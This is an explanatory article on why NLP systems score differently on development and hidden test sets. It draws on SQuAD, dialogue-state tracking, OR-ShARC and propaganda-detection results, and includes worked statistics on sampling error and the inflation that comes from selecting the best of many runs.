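# Gaps between development and test scores in NLP benchmarks and their causes

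## What are development and test sets, and how do leaderboards use them?

A benchmark in natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds software to handle human language, is a collection of examples with correct answers and a rule for scoring a system's output against them. Most benchmarks are divided into three sets. Developers train their system on the training set and compare versions of it on the development set, or dev set, also called the validation set. They report its score on the test set in papers and on leaderboards, which are public rankings of systems. Many organisers publish the dev answers but withhold the test answers, in which case the test set is called "hidden".

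A system rarely gets the same score on the development and test sets. The dev-test gap is its dev score minus its test score. On some benchmarks the gap exceeds ten points out of a hundred, on others it stays near zero, and sometimes it is negative. Builders make most of their decisions by dev score, so a large gap can mean that they picked the wrong system, or at least overestimated the right one.

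### What builders do with each set

A neural network contains millions or billions of adjustable numbers. During training, a program repeatedly runs the network on the training examples and adjusts those numbers slightly to bring its outputs closer to the right answers. One full pass over the examples is called an epoch.

A system's score on the training set is a poor measure of its quality, because a system with enough adjustable parameters can memorise its training examples. An early example comes from the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD), which contains more than 100,000 questions that crowdworkers wrote about Wikipedia passages. The answer to each question is a stretch of text in its passage. In *SQuAD*, Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) trained a fairly simple statistical model on the dataset. The model scored 91.7% on the training questions and 51.0% on the dev questions,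 measured by word overlap with the right answer.

Builders need examples that the system has not trained on, and the dev set provides them. As van der Goot describes in *We Need to Talk About train-dev-test Splits* (2021), builders traditionally use the dev set to compare versions of a system during development and reserve the test set for confirming the final answer. With neural networks, they also began to use the dev set during training. A network that trains for too many epochs starts to fit quirks of its training examples, so builders usually score it on the dev set after every epoch and keep the version with the best score, a practice called early stopping. Van der Goot points out that this choice differs from others because builders make it again in every training run. The dev set in effect becomes part of the training procedure.

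Builders also use the dev set to choose settings that training does not adjust, such as the size of the network or how quickly training changes its weights. For example, Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018), in *Know What You Don't Know*, tested systems on SQuAD 2.0, a later version of SQuAD that mixes in questions with no answer in the passage. The systems estimate the probability that a question is unanswerable and abstain when the estimate exceeds a threshold. For each system, they chose the threshold with the highest dev score and applied it to the test set. This worked slightly better than taking the system's most likely output. They suggested this was because about a third of the training questions are unanswerable, against roughly half in the dev and test sets. Tuning one threshold on 11,873 questions can hardly distort the dev score, but choosing dozens of settings over hundreds of runs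 can, because each choice based on the dev score biases that score upward.

The test set has one proper use, the final measurement, and it keeps its value only as long as nobody bases decisions on it.

How the organisers split the data matters as much as how builders use it. For SQuAD, Rajpurkar and colleagues sampled 536 articles at random from the 10,000 most prominent in English Wikipedia, then randomly assigned 80% of the articles to training and 10% each to dev and test. Because each article went into only one set, no test question is about a passage from the training data. The random assignment also means that the dev and test articles differ only by chance, at least in subject and style. Many benchmarks draw the two sets from different sources, so their scores can differ even if every builder uses the data properly.

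### One submission to the SQuAD leaderboard

A builder first downloads the training and dev sets, both with answers, and the official scoring script from Stanford's leaderboard page. The system reads the dev passages and questions and writes its predicted answers to a file. The script compares this file with the dev answers and prints the scores. The builder does all this on their own computer and can repeat it any number of times without anyone else knowing.

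Once the dev score looks good enough, the builder uploads the system itself to CodaLab, a platform for running other people's experiments. The upload contains the code, the files it depends on, a packaged software environment and the command that starts the program. The builder must first get it to run on the public dev set there. Then, as Rajpurkar, Koo and Liang explain in *CS224n Competition on The Stanford Question Answering Dataset with CodaLab* (2017), the organisers rerun the same job with the hidden test set in place of the dev set. CodaLab's access controls prevent the builder from seeing the test questions. The builder receives official scores on both sets, and the results feed the public ranking. CodaLab's documentation includes a ready-made script that makes the same swap for other competitions.

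The organisers run the same frozen program on both sets, so a gap between its two scores cannot come from a late change to the system or a different scoring script. This also prevents training on the test answers. Builders can still look at the test score, revise the system and submit again, and each round leaks a little information about the test set.

Some organisers limit the leak by capping submissions. The guidance for SemEval-2020, part of a long-running series of NLP competitions, recommends at most ten submissions during the official evaluation, and SemEval suggests counting only the last valid one. In the practice phase, which uses separate trial data, teams may submit up to 999 times. Hidden test sets have also spread beyond competitions. In July 2026 the US standards agency NIST announced a programme that scores AI models on datasets their developers cannot access. According to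 PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, the programme is meant to keep test material out of training data, where it would inflate the scores.

### Exact match, F1 and joint goal accuracy

SQuAD systems get two scores. Exact match is the percentage of questions on which the predicted answer is identical to a reference answer, and F1 gives partial credit for overlapping words. Both ignore punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the".

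A question from a Stanford course handout shows the difference. The passage recounts that police returned Nikola Tesla to the town of Gospic in 1879 "for not having a residence permit", and the question asks why. The reference answer is "not having a residence permit". Suppose a system answers "not having a permit". The strings differ, so exact match is 0. For F1, drop the articles and count words. All three of the system's words appear in the reference, so precision is 3/3. The reference has four words and the system found three of them, so recall is 3/4. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

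F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 1 × 0.75 / 1.75 ≈ 0.86

Each answerable dev and test question has several reference answers from different crowdworkers, usually three, and the system's prediction is scored against the one it matches best. If one of the other crowdworkers had written "not having a permit", the same prediction would have scored 1 on both measures. The benchmark's F1 is the average over all questions.

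Dialogue state tracking benchmarks measure how well a program that books restaurants or trains keeps a running record of what the user wants. The record is a list of slots, such as area, cuisine and party size, with their values. Joint goal accuracy is the share of turns at which the entire record is right. If a user wants an Indian restaurant in the centre for two people, and the system gets the area and cuisine right but records three people, that turn scores 0, the same as if the system had recorded nothing.

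The measure is even harsher because the record carries over from turn to turn. If the system records the wrong party size at the second turn of a four-turn conversation and never corrects it, the third and fourth turns also score 0, even if the system catches every new detail in them. Joint goal accuracy for the conversation is then 25%. Kim, Yoon and colleagues measured this effect in *Mismatch between Multi-turn Dialogue and its Evaluation Metric in Dialogue State Tracking* (2022), using MultiWOZ 2.1, a corrected version of a widely used dialogue dataset. One strong system had the record wrong at the last turn in 642 of 999 test conversations, and in most of those the first mistake came near the beginning.

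Slot accuracy, an alternative to joint goal accuracy, scores every possible slot separately, which makes it too lenient. MultiWOZ has 30 slots, most of them empty in any given conversation, and a system gets credit for leaving them empty. The system that Kim and colleagues examined scored 97.4% on slot accuracy but 52.4% on joint goal accuracy. Researchers still report both, as in *Dynamic Knowledge Fusion for Multi-Domain Dialogue State Tracking* (2026), but most comparisons use joint goal accuracy.

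Joint goal accuracy also magnifies small differences between sets, which helps to explain why dialogue benchmarks can show such large gaps. Suppose that a system gets each slot right with probability 0.95, that mistakes are independent, and that the record holds ten slots. The whole record is then right with probability 0.95 to the tenth power, about 60%. If the test conversations are slightly harder and the per-slot figure falls to 0.93, the joint figure falls to about 48%, so a drop of two points per slot becomes a drop of nearly twelve. Real mistakes are not independent, but the effect is in the same direction. *The Eighth Dialog System Technology Challenge* (2019) reports that the organisers' baseline averaged 56.0% on individual slots and only 25.4% on the joint measure. That competition relaxed the measure slightly by giving partial credit for near matches on slots with an open-ended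 range of values, such as names.

### How far chance moves a score

A test set is a sample, so a system's score on it is an estimate of its population score, the score it would get on unlimited fresh examples of the same kind. Nobody observes the population score directly, and the chance difference between the two scores is called sampling error. NIST's publication AI 800-3 makes the same distinction between "benchmark accuracy" and "generalized accuracy", which ExecutiveGov summarizes as performance on a fixed set of questions and performance across a broader population of similar questions.

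For a measure that gives each question 0 or 1, its typical size follows from a short calculation. If the system answers a fraction p of the population correctly, the result on one random question has variance p(1 − p). Averaging n independent questions divides the variance by n, and the square root gives the standard error:

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

At 80% accuracy, the standard error is about 1.3 points for a test set of 1,000 questions and 0.4 points for one of 10,000. The observed score falls within two standard errors of the population score roughly 95% of the time, so the margin with 1,000 questions is about 2.5 points either way. Reducing the standard error to a quarter of its size requires sixteen times as many questions.

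The standard error of a dev-test gap is the square root of the sum of the two scores' squared standard errors. SQuAD 1.1 has 10,570 dev questions and 9,533 test questions. At 80% exact match, the standard errors are 0.39 points for dev and 0.41 for test, which gives about 0.57 for the gap. A one-point gap on SQuAD could therefore be due to chance. With 1,000 questions in each set, a three-point gap could be too.

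The simple formula does not hold for fractional scores such as F1. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) covers this case, where the right method is to compute the variance of the individual scores and divide it by n. Scores between 0 and 1 never vary more than zeros and ones with the same average, so the simple formula can overstate the uncertainty but not understate it.

Clustered questions are a more serious problem because they make the formula underestimate the standard error. Several questions about one passage tend to be easy or hard together, so they carry less information than the same number of unrelated questions. On two popular evaluations, standard errors that account for clustering were up to three times larger than the simple ones. SQuAD's 9,533 test questions come from only 46 articles. Turns in the same conversation share mistakes almost by construction. At 52% accuracy, the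 7,368 test turns in MultiWOZ 2.1 would give a standard error of 0.6 points if they were independent, but they come from 999 conversations, and counting each conversation as one observation gives 1.6 points. The true standard error is probably between the two.

### Three parts of a dev-test gap

Miller, Krauth and colleagues give a useful piece of bookkeeping in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (2020). They compared SQuAD's old test set with new test sets that they had collected themselves, and they split the difference between a system's results on the two into three terms. The same algebra works with the dev set in place of the old test set and the hidden test set in place of the new one. Write D and T for the system's dev and test scores, and P(D) and P(T) for its population scores on examples of the dev kind and of the test kind. Then

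D − T = [D − P(D)] + [P(D) − P(T)] + [P(T) − T]

The equation always holds, because the population scores cancel.

D − P(D) is the bias from having used the dev set plus the chance error from the particular examples in it. For a system that nobody tuned on the dev set, this difference is as likely to be negative as positive. Choosing versions by dev score favours those whose chance error raised their scores, which biases the difference upward.

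P(D) − P(T) is the part of the gap caused by distribution shift, meaning that the two sets contain different kinds of examples. Builders cannot reduce it through restraint. It can be positive or negative, because the test examples may be harder or easier than the development examples.

P(T) − T is the sampling error of the test score. As long as the builder has not used the test set to make choices, this error averages zero and the standard error gives its likely size. Miller and colleagues could rely on this because they collected their new questions after the systems were finished. On a leaderboard, a builder who submits many times and reports the best result raises T, which shrinks the gap and can make it negative.

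Suppose a system scores 86.0 on dev and 83.0 on test, and would score 85.0 on the full population of dev-like examples and 83.5 on that of test-like ones. Of the 3.0-point gap, 1.0 comes from use of the dev set, 1.5 from the difference between the two kinds of examples, and 0.5 from an unlucky test sample, but a leaderboard shows only the total.

Human scores on SQuAD are a rare example of a gap between dev and test scores that tuning did not cause. Rajpurkar and colleagues scored one crowdworker's answer to each question against the others' answers and got an F1 of 90.5% on the dev set and 86.8% on the test set. Nobody had selected the crowdworkers by their dev score, and 3.7 points is far more than sampling error would produce on sets of this size if the questions were independent. The most likely cause is some difference in the questions or in the reference answers. The gap did not last,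 as Stanford lists a human F1 of 91.2% for version 1.1 of the test set. Miller and colleagues found that systems built on version 1.1 score almost the same on its dev and test sets.

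## How large are the gaps, and do scores always fall?

SQuAD is the best place to start because most other benchmarks have paired scores for only a handful of systems. Developers submit whole programs to the SQuAD leaderboard, so researchers can run them again years later. Miller and colleagues reran more than 100 systems, ranging from early neural systems from 2016 to large networks such as BERT and XLNet, which were first trained on large amounts of ordinary text and then adapted to question answering.

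### Dev and test scores on SQuAD

On SQuAD, dev and hidden test scores rose by nearly the same amount as systems improved, even though by 2020 developers had been tuning on the public dev answers for almost four years. If that tuning had inflated the dev scores, the test scores should have lagged further behind. Miller and colleagues plotted each system's dev F1 against its test F1, and the points lay close to a straight line with a slope of 0.97, so ten more points on one set went with nearly ten more on the other. A slope near 1 would still allow a constant gap, but the scores were also nearly equal.

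Three systems did not lie on the line, and all three had been trained on the dev set. One of them, XLNet-123++, scored 94.9 F1 on the hidden test set, the same as XLNet-123, a submission that did lie on the line. On questions that Miller and colleagues wrote later, the two scored within 0.1 of each other. Training on the dev answers distorted the dev score without visibly improving the other scores.

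### The same systems on new questions

Model builders had also seen their test scores and submitted again, so the dev and test scores could have risen together. To check, Miller and colleagues collected four new test sets by repeating the original procedure.

For the first set, they drew 48 articles from the same list of 10,000 Wikipedia articles, used the text as it stood around June 2016, when SQuAD came out, and matched the passage lengths. Crowdworkers saw the same instructions and interface and received the same pay, adjusted for inflation. One worker wrote up to five questions on a paragraph, and others supplied at least two more answers to each question. The replication was imperfect because the original task platform no longer existed and each worker covered at most five paragraphs instead of a whole article.

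On the 7,938 new Wikipedia questions, the systems' F1 differed from their old test scores by 1.5 points on average, and by at most 2.7 points for 95% of the systems. Higher-scoring systems lost more. One widely used version of BiDAF, an older design, fell from 77.2 to 76.5, while XLNet fell from 95.1 to 92.3.

Two facts count against overfitting among the leaders as the cause of that pattern. First, overfitting should make old test scores keep rising while scores on new questions level off, but the points followed a straight line with a slope of 0.92 up to the top of the leaderboard. Second, people lost as much as XLNet did, without any tuning to the test set. Three of the researchers practised on 500 training questions, then answered about 1,000 questions from the original dev set and about 1,000 from each new set. They averaged 95.1 F1 on the old questions and 92.4 on the new Wikipedia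 ones. The new questions or their reference answers probably make high scores a little harder to get.

The other three sets were built with the same procedure but took their passages from New York Times articles from 2015, Reddit posts from January 2016 and Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products. Each set had roughly 10,000 questions. The systems' F1 fell by 3.8 points on the New York Times, 14.0 on Reddit and 17.4 on Amazon, while human scores fell by 0.1, 2.9 and 3.0. Since people had already lost 2.7 points on fresh Wikipedia questions, the unfamiliar text may explain little of their loss on Reddit and Amazon, but it explains nearly all of the systems' loss.

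Stronger systems lost fewer points when the text changed. On Amazon reviews, the old BiDAF system lost 21.0 points and XLNet-123 lost 9.2. But the original XLNet lost nearly 10 points of F1 and 40 points of exact match on the New York Times, far more than closely related models. Converting the newspaper's unusual punctuation characters to plain ones did not help.

These figures change a good deal with the measure used. The average drops in exact match were 4.6 points on new Wikipedia questions, 5.75 on the New York Times, 20.0 on Reddit and 24.8 on Amazon. Exact match counts any disagreement about where an answer begins or ends as an error, so it is more sensitive to slight differences in how a new group of crowdworkers marks answers.

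Miller and colleagues also tried to predict the drops from the mix of questions in each test set. They calculated each system's F1 on every type of answer (dates, names, clauses and so on) in the SQuAD dev set, then averaged those scores, weighting each type by its share of the new set. For example, a system that scores 100 on noun phrases and 75 on places would average 87.5 on an equal mix, but 82.5 on a mix of 30% noun phrases and 70% places. On Reddit this method predicted a loss of two to three points, but the observed loss was 14. Reweighting by how much a question's grammar differs from that of the sentence that answers it predicted a loss of 1.9 points, and reweighting by the kind of reasoning needed predicted almost none. The categories that researchers normally use to describe question-answering data do not capture what makes Reddit posts hard for these systems.

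### Scores that rise from dev to test

BERT scored higher on the SQuAD test sets than on the dev sets. *BERT* (2018), the paper that introduced the model, reports that a single network scored 91.1 F1 on the SQuAD 1.1 dev set and 91.8 on the test set, while an ensemble of seven networks scored 92.2 on dev and 93.2 on test. On SQuAD 2.0, the single network scored 81.9 on dev and 83.1 on test, even though its threshold for abstaining was chosen to maximize dev F1, which should if anything have favoured the dev score.

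Other scores in the same comparison also rise. An ensemble called R.M. Reader gains 0.6 F1 on version 1.1, and people gain 0.5 on version 2.0. These rises are not independent evidence, because all the systems for one version answer the same two sets of questions, and slightly easier test questions would raise every score. The rises are also small. With about 10,000 questions in each set, the ensemble's gain of 1.2 points in exact match is around two and a half standard errors if questions are independent. But each set comes from fewer than 50 articles, so the questions are not independent, and chance remains a reasonable explanation.

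BERT's results on two other benchmarks show how much the gap between dev and test scores depends on the data. On SWAG, where a system picks the most plausible continuation of a sentence from four options, the larger version of BERT scored 86.6% on dev and 86.3% on test. On CoNLL-2003, where a system marks the names of people, places and organisations in text, it scored 96.6 F1 on dev and 92.8 on test. BERT's developers chose its settings on the CoNLL dev set, so tuning could explain some of the 3.8-point drop. However, the smaller BERT dropped 4.0 points, and ELMo, an earlier system from a different group, dropped 3.5. Separate teams are unlikely to have overfitted by such similar amounts, so a difference between the dev and test sets is a better explanation.

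### The number of reference answers

Exact match and F1 compare each prediction with only the closest reference answer, so if a test set has more reference answers per question than the dev set, test scores rise for a reason unrelated to the systems.

This happened on NQ-open, a benchmark of real search queries that a system must answer without being given a passage. *AmbigQA* (2020) traces the problem to how the benchmark was built. Its dev and test questions both come from an older dataset, Natural Questions, but one annotator had answered each dev question and five had answered each test question. The test set therefore has an average of 1.8 different reference answers per question, compared with 1.2 in the dev set.

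The number of annotators also changed which questions entered the benchmark. NQ-open includes a question if at least one annotator found a short answer to it. If a random annotator has a 50% chance of finding one, the question is included half the time with one annotator and about 97% of the time (1 − 0.5⁵) with five. The test set thus has more of the borderline questions that people often fail to answer.

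The two effects almost cancel under the official scoring. Four systems had gaps between −1.7 and +0.2 points of exact match. When the researchers accepted only the first reference answer for each question, the same systems scored 5 to 8 points lower on test than on dev. The best of them had 42.0 on dev and 42.2 on test under the official rule, and 38.8 and 31.1 under the stricter one. The researchers considered overfitting to the dev set unlikely, because the drop was consistent across systems and did not appear on other datasets where the systems had been tested. The gap also appeared when they collected new answers to these questions under uniform conditions. Their best system then scored 42.3 on dev and 35.9 on test on a measure of how many valid answers it finds.

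The evidence needed to explain BERT's rise on SQuAD the same way is missing. For the original dataset, Rajpurkar and colleagues did not report the average number of reference answers per question separately for the dev and test sets. Rajpurkar and colleagues later gathered 4.8 answers per question for SQuAD 2.0 to estimate human accuracy by majority vote, but that figure doesn't show whether the test set has more reference answers than the dev set.

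On the first version of SQuAD, humans scored 3.7 points lower on the test set than on the development set, while the statistical model that Rajpurkar and colleagues built scored exactly 51.0 on both. This makes any simple explanation of the human gap doubtful. If poorer reference answers had caused it, the model's score should have fallen somewhat too. Two sets can evidently be equally hard for a model but not for humans.

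Human scores also fell from dev to test on FQuAD, a French dataset modelled on SQuAD. *FQuAD* (2020) treats two of the three human answers to each question as references and scores the third against them, rotating through all three. In the first version, people got 79.5% exact match on dev and 78.4% on test. The organisers then added 3,405 test questions, on which people got 74.1%. In the enlarged version, the human scores were 78.3% on dev and 75.9% on test, so the gap grew from 1.1 to 2.4 points with no system tuning involved.

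### Dialogue: answering from rule texts

OR-ShARC tests systems that apply written rules to a person's situation. A user might ask whether a government loan meets their needs. The system searches 651 rule texts for the relevant ones, then decides whether to answer yes, answer no, call the question irrelevant to the rules, or ask for more information first. If it decides to ask, it must also write the question, such as whether the user needs a direct loan.

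*Smoothing Dialogue States for Open Conversational Machine Reading* (Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) reports dev and test scores for seven systems, each averaged over five training runs with different random seeds. The dev set has 1,105 examples and the test set 2,373. The three weakest systems had gaps in decision accuracy of 0.4, 1.3 and −0.7 points, where a negative gap means the test score was higher. The next system had a gap of 2.6 points, and the three strongest had gaps of 3.2, 4.1 and 4.0. The best system, OSCAR, scored 80.5% on dev and 76.5% on test.

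On OR-ShARC, the gap widens as systems improve, unlike the dev-test gap on SQuAD. Repeated tuning on a dev set of barely a thousand examples would produce this pattern, as would a test set whose extra difficulty lies in examples that weak systems get wrong anyway. The published figures also understate the uncertainty in the scores. Zhang and colleagues give OSCAR's accuracy as 80.5 ± 0.5, but the ±0.5 is the standard deviation between training runs on the same questions and leaves out sampling error. The formula for a dev-test gap gives a standard error of about 1.5 points here, and a larger one if systems tend to get examples from the same conversation right or wrong together. OSCAR's four-point gap is therefore probably real, but its size is uncertain.

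The parts of a single system can also have gaps of opposite sign. OSCAR finds rule texts by combining a keyword search with a learned one. This combined search ranked the right rule text first for 66.3% of dev examples and 79.8% of test examples, a rise of 13.5 points, while the accuracy of the final decision fell by four points. Roughly half the examples in each set concern rule texts that also appear in the training data, and on those the search did about equally well, at 84.6% on dev and 83.7% on test. On rule texts absent from training, its score rose from 51.2% on dev to 76.9% on test. Some of the new rule texts in the test set must be easier to find by their wording, because the score of the keyword search alone, which does not learn from the training examples, rose by a similar amount, from 46.9% to 70.4%.

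Scores for the follow-up questions did not all change in the same direction either. On a measure of word overlap with a question written by a person, the three weakest systems scored 0.4 to 2.7 points higher on test than on dev, while the four stronger ones scored 1.6 to 5.8 points lower. OSCAR scored 64.6 on this measure for rule texts it had seen in training and 34.9 for new ones. Given that difference, the same system would score about three points lower on a test set whose share of new rule texts was ten percentage points higher.

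### Detecting propaganda

*Findings of the NLP4IF-2019 Shared Task on Fine-Grained Propaganda Detection* (Da San Martino, Barrón-Cedeño and Nakov, 2019) describes a competition to detect propaganda in news articles. In the sentence-level task, systems decided whether each sentence contained propaganda. In the fragment-level task, they marked the exact passages and identified which of 18 techniques, such as name-calling or appeals to fear, each one used. Teams first competed on a dev set with a live leaderboard. The organisers then released the test articles and gave teams a few days to submit predictions, without immediate feedback on their scores.

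Of the 20 teams that appear in both sentence-level rankings, 19 scored lower on the test set than on the dev set, and the median loss was 7.0 points of F1. Tha3aroon, which led the dev ranking, fell from 68.8 to 61.4 and finished sixth. The winner, ltuorp, had ranked sixth on the dev set and lost 3.8 points.

Da San Martino and colleagues suggested that the teams had overfitted to the dev set. They noted that ltuorp had chosen its settings on part of the training data as well as the dev set, to make the system more robust. The submission counts are consistent with overfitting. In the sentence-level task, 35 teams made 2,538 submissions, about 73 each. In the fragment-level task, 21 teams made 527, about 25 each, and scores were steadier. The winner, newspeak, went from 24.2 to 24.9. Of the other six teams in both rankings, four gained a point or less and two lost 2.3 and 4.6 points.

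But the organisers' own baseline points to a second cause. For the sentence-level task they trained a logistic regression classifier with default settings and a single input, the length of the sentence. It had nothing to tune, yet its F1 fell by 3.9 points, from 47.3 to 43.5. Its recall, the share of propaganda sentences that it found, hardly changed. Its precision, the share of flagged sentences that really were propaganda, dropped from 44.4% to 38.8%. Precision falls like this when propaganda is rarer in the test set, because a classifier that flags sentences at the same rate then raises more false alarms. A better system would not necessarily lose the same amount for this reason, but the baseline's loss makes it likely that a good part of the median seven-point drop came from the change in articles and that overfitting caused some of the rest.

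The table sets the sizes of the sets beside the scores. Gaps are dev minus test, calculated before rounding.

| Benchmark and measure | System | Dev set | Test set | Dev score | Test score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 1.1, F1 | BERT, single network | 10,570 questions | 9,533 questions | 91.1 | 91.8 | −0.7 |
| SQuAD 1.1, F1 | BERT, ensemble | 10,570 questions | 9,533 questions | 92.2 | 93.2 | −1.0 |
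| OR-ShARC, decision accuracy | DISCERN | 1,105 examples | 2,373 examples | 66.0 | 66.7 | −0.7 |
| OR-ShARC, decision accuracy | OSCAR | 1,105 examples | 2,373 examples | 80.5 | 76.5 | 4.0 |
| OR-ShARC, right rule text ranked first | OSCAR's combined search | 1,105 examples | 2,373 examples | 66.3 | 79.8 | −13.5 |
| Propaganda, sentence-level F1 | Tha3aroon | 2,235 sentences | 3,526 sentences | 68.8 | 61.4 | 7.5 |
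| Propaganda, sentence-level F1 | ltuorp | 2,235 sentences | 3,526 sentences | 67.0 | 63.2 | 3.8 |
| Propaganda, sentence-level F1 | Length-only baseline | 2,235 sentences | 3,526 sentences | 47.3 | 43.5 | 3.9 |
| Propaganda, fragment-level F1 | newspeak | 61 articles | 86 articles | 24.2 | 24.9 | −0.7 |

The gap sizes in the last column do not show what caused them. OSCAR, ltuorp and the baseline all lost about four points, but tuning cannot explain the baseline's loss. A gap of −0.7 appears three times. For BERT, it reflects a tendency, shared across systems, to score slightly higher on SQuAD's test questions. For DISCERN, it is smaller than the variation between training runs, which had a standard deviation of 1.6 points on the dev set.

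The two scores for newspeak may come from different systems. Unlike teams on the SQuAD leaderboard, those in the propaganda competition submitted only predictions and could change their systems between the two phases. The competition's largest drop, from 65.5 to 18.3 by the team SBnLP, looks more like the result of a faulty submission than of overfitting.

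## How much does choosing the best of many runs inflate a dev score?

The effect of choosing a system by its dev score is easier to calculate than that of any other possible cause of these gaps. It depends mainly on how many questions the dev set has, how many versions of the system the builder tries, and how often those versions disagree.

### Why the winner's score is too high

Suppose a researcher trains the same network three times from different random starting points, and each version would answer 80% of an unlimited supply of questions correctly. On a dev set of 1,000 questions, they score 78.9%, 80.2% and 81.5%. The researcher keeps the third version and reports 81.5%. The extra 1.5 points are luck, because the dev set happened to contain more questions that this version gets right. That luck doesn't carry over to the different questions in the test set, so the version's expected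 test score is 80%.

None of the three dev scores is biased on its own. The bias comes from keeping the highest, and it appears whatever the distribution of scores looks like. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, give a short proof. Let F(x) be the probability that one version scores x or less. If k versions are independent, the probability that all of them score x or less, and hence that the best one does, is F(x)^k. Raising a number between 0 and 1 to a higher power makes it smaller, so the best score is less likely than a single score to fall below any given mark. The average excess is the area between the two curves:

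average of the best − average of one = ∫ [F(x) − F(x)^k] dx

The area is zero only if every version always gets the same score.

### The size for equal, independent versions

A score averaged over many questions follows a normal distribution closely. A version with population score p therefore gets a dev score of about p + s × Z, where s is the standard error and Z is a random draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If k versions share the same p and their luck is independent, the winner is the one with the largest Z. Call the average value of that largest draw m(k). The winner's dev score then exceeds its population score by an average of

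inflation = s × m(k)

The expected test score is still p if the test questions are of the same kind, so this is also the expected dev-test gap.

The value of m(k) is 0.56 for two versions, 1.87 for 20, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. At 80% accuracy on 1,000 dev questions, where s is 1.26 points, the dev score of the best of 20 versions is about 2.4 points too high. With 10,000 questions, the inflation falls to about 0.75 points.

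The number of questions in the dev set affects the inflation much more than the number of versions tried. Going from 20 versions to 1,000 raises the inflation by less than three quarters, while cutting the dev set from 10,000 questions to 1,000 more than triples it. A builder with a large dev set can therefore try many versions without inflating the score much.

In practice, k is hard to determine because papers rarely report every run. Early stopping adds to k unless the builder uses a separate set to choose the stopping point. But checkpoints from neighbouring epochs give nearly the same answers, so ten of them add much less than ten separate runs would.

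### Versions that agree with each other

Independence is the least realistic assumption in this calculation. All the versions answer the same dev questions, and when one gets a question wrong, the others usually do too. A dev set that happens to be easy raises every version's score but doesn't affect which one scores highest.

To see how much this matters, split each version's luck into a shared part and a private part. If the scores of any two versions correlate at r, then

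Z = √r × C + √(1 − r) × U

where C is the same draw for every version and U is a separate draw for each. C averages zero and cannot change the ranking. Only the private draws compete, so

inflation = s × √(1 − r) × m(k)

If the versions have a correlation of 0.75, the inflation is half of what it would be if they were independent. The correlation between two versions depends on how often one gets a question right and the other gets it wrong. If both have accuracy p and this happens on a share d of the questions, their correlation r is given by 1 − r = d / (2p(1 − p)). At 80% accuracy, independent versions would disagree on 32% of questions, and versions that disagree on 8% have a correlation of 0.75.

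The table gives the inflation in points for equally good versions at 80% accuracy.

| Versions tried | m(k) | 1,000 questions, independent | 1,000 questions, r = 0.75 | 10,000 questions, independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.2 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 4.1 | 2.0 | 1.3 |

These figures fit what Miller and colleagues found on SQuAD. With 10,570 dev questions and a correlation of 0.75, even the best of 100 versions would gain only about half a point, too little to distinguish from sampling error.

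Choosing the best of many runs probably explains only part of OSCAR's four-point gap between dev and test scores on OR-ShARC. The dev set has 1,105 examples, which gives a standard error of 1.2 points, so it would take more than a thousand independent, equally good versions for selection to inflate the dev score by four points. Clustered examples could make the true standard error 50% larger, and about fifty independent versions would then be enough. But versions of one system are far from independent, so choosing among them inflates the score less.

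### When some versions really are better

Researchers try different versions of a system because they expect some to be better. The best version's dev-set lead over the average version comes partly from real quality and partly from luck, and only the lead from quality carries over to the test set.

If the versions' population scores have a standard deviation of t and their private luck has a standard deviation of u, the real share of the best version's lead over the average is, on average, t² / (t² + u²). With 1,000 questions and a correlation of 0.75, u is 0.63 points. If t is also 0.63, the best of 20 versions leads the average by about 1.7 dev points. Half of that lead is real, so the builder gains about 0.8 points of quality and reports a score about 0.8 points too high. If the versions are equally good, the reported score is about 1.2 points too high and quality does not improve.

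Choosing the best run therefore inflates the dev score most when it improves the system least. Versions with different designs or amounts of training data may differ in quality by several points. When runs of the same design differ only in their random seeds (the numbers that fix a network's starting values and other chance elements of training), the differences between their scores are mostly luck.

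In *Why Comparing Single Performance Scores Does Not Allow to Draw Conclusions*, Reimers and Gurevych (2018) trained the same network 100,000 times with different random seeds on each of seven tasks that involve labeling words in sentences, such as marking names or events. They randomly split the runs for each task into two halves and treated the halves as competing methods. A thousand times per task, they drew 50 runs from each half, kept the run with the highest dev score from each 50, and ran a standard significance test on the test scores of the two selected runs.

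Since the two "methods" were identical, a sound procedure should have found a significant difference at most 5% of the time. This one found a difference in 9% to 29% of cases, depending on the task. The significance test worked properly, because some runs did produce better networks than others, but choosing by dev score did not reliably find those networks. On the English names task, 95% of pairs of single runs came within 0.83 F1 of each other on the test set. When each run in the pair was the best of 50 by dev score, that range was 0.67, only about a fifth smaller.

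Dev and test scores were weakly correlated across runs on every task, with rank correlations from −0.02 to 0.42 and a value of 0.23 on the English names task. If the dev and test sets are the same size and of the same kind, this correlation estimates the share of a winning run's dev lead that is real, t² / (t² + u²). By this estimate, about a quarter of a dev lead on the names task was real. The estimate is rough because the two sets for that task differ in kind, as BERT's 3.8-point drop from dev to test suggests.

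The same experiments also show why the dev set matters for the test score. In an example from Reimers and Gurevych, two networks both score 78% on the dev set, but one has a population score of 80% and was unlucky, while the other has a population score of 76% and was lucky. On the test set they might score 81% and 75%. The builder can't tell from the dev scores which network is better, so the choice between them is random.

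When two networks have the same dev score, the difference between their test scores includes the sampling errors of both their dev and test scores. On a task of finding events in news text, 95% of pairs of networks with the same dev score differed by at most 3.7 F1 on the test set. Reimers and Gurevych's algebra implies that a small dev set leaves the final test score more to chance, though they did not test this with dev sets of different sizes.

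### What tuning on the test set reveals

In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) give the most direct measurement of the selection effect, although they set out to measure how much a model builder gains by breaking the usual rule against choosing hyperparameters on the test set.

Because the organisers of GLUE, a collection of English language-understanding tasks, withhold the test answers, many researchers tune on the dev set and report scores on the same set. Fregonara and colleagues give the example of RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, whose published code keeps the saved version with the highest dev score and reports that score.

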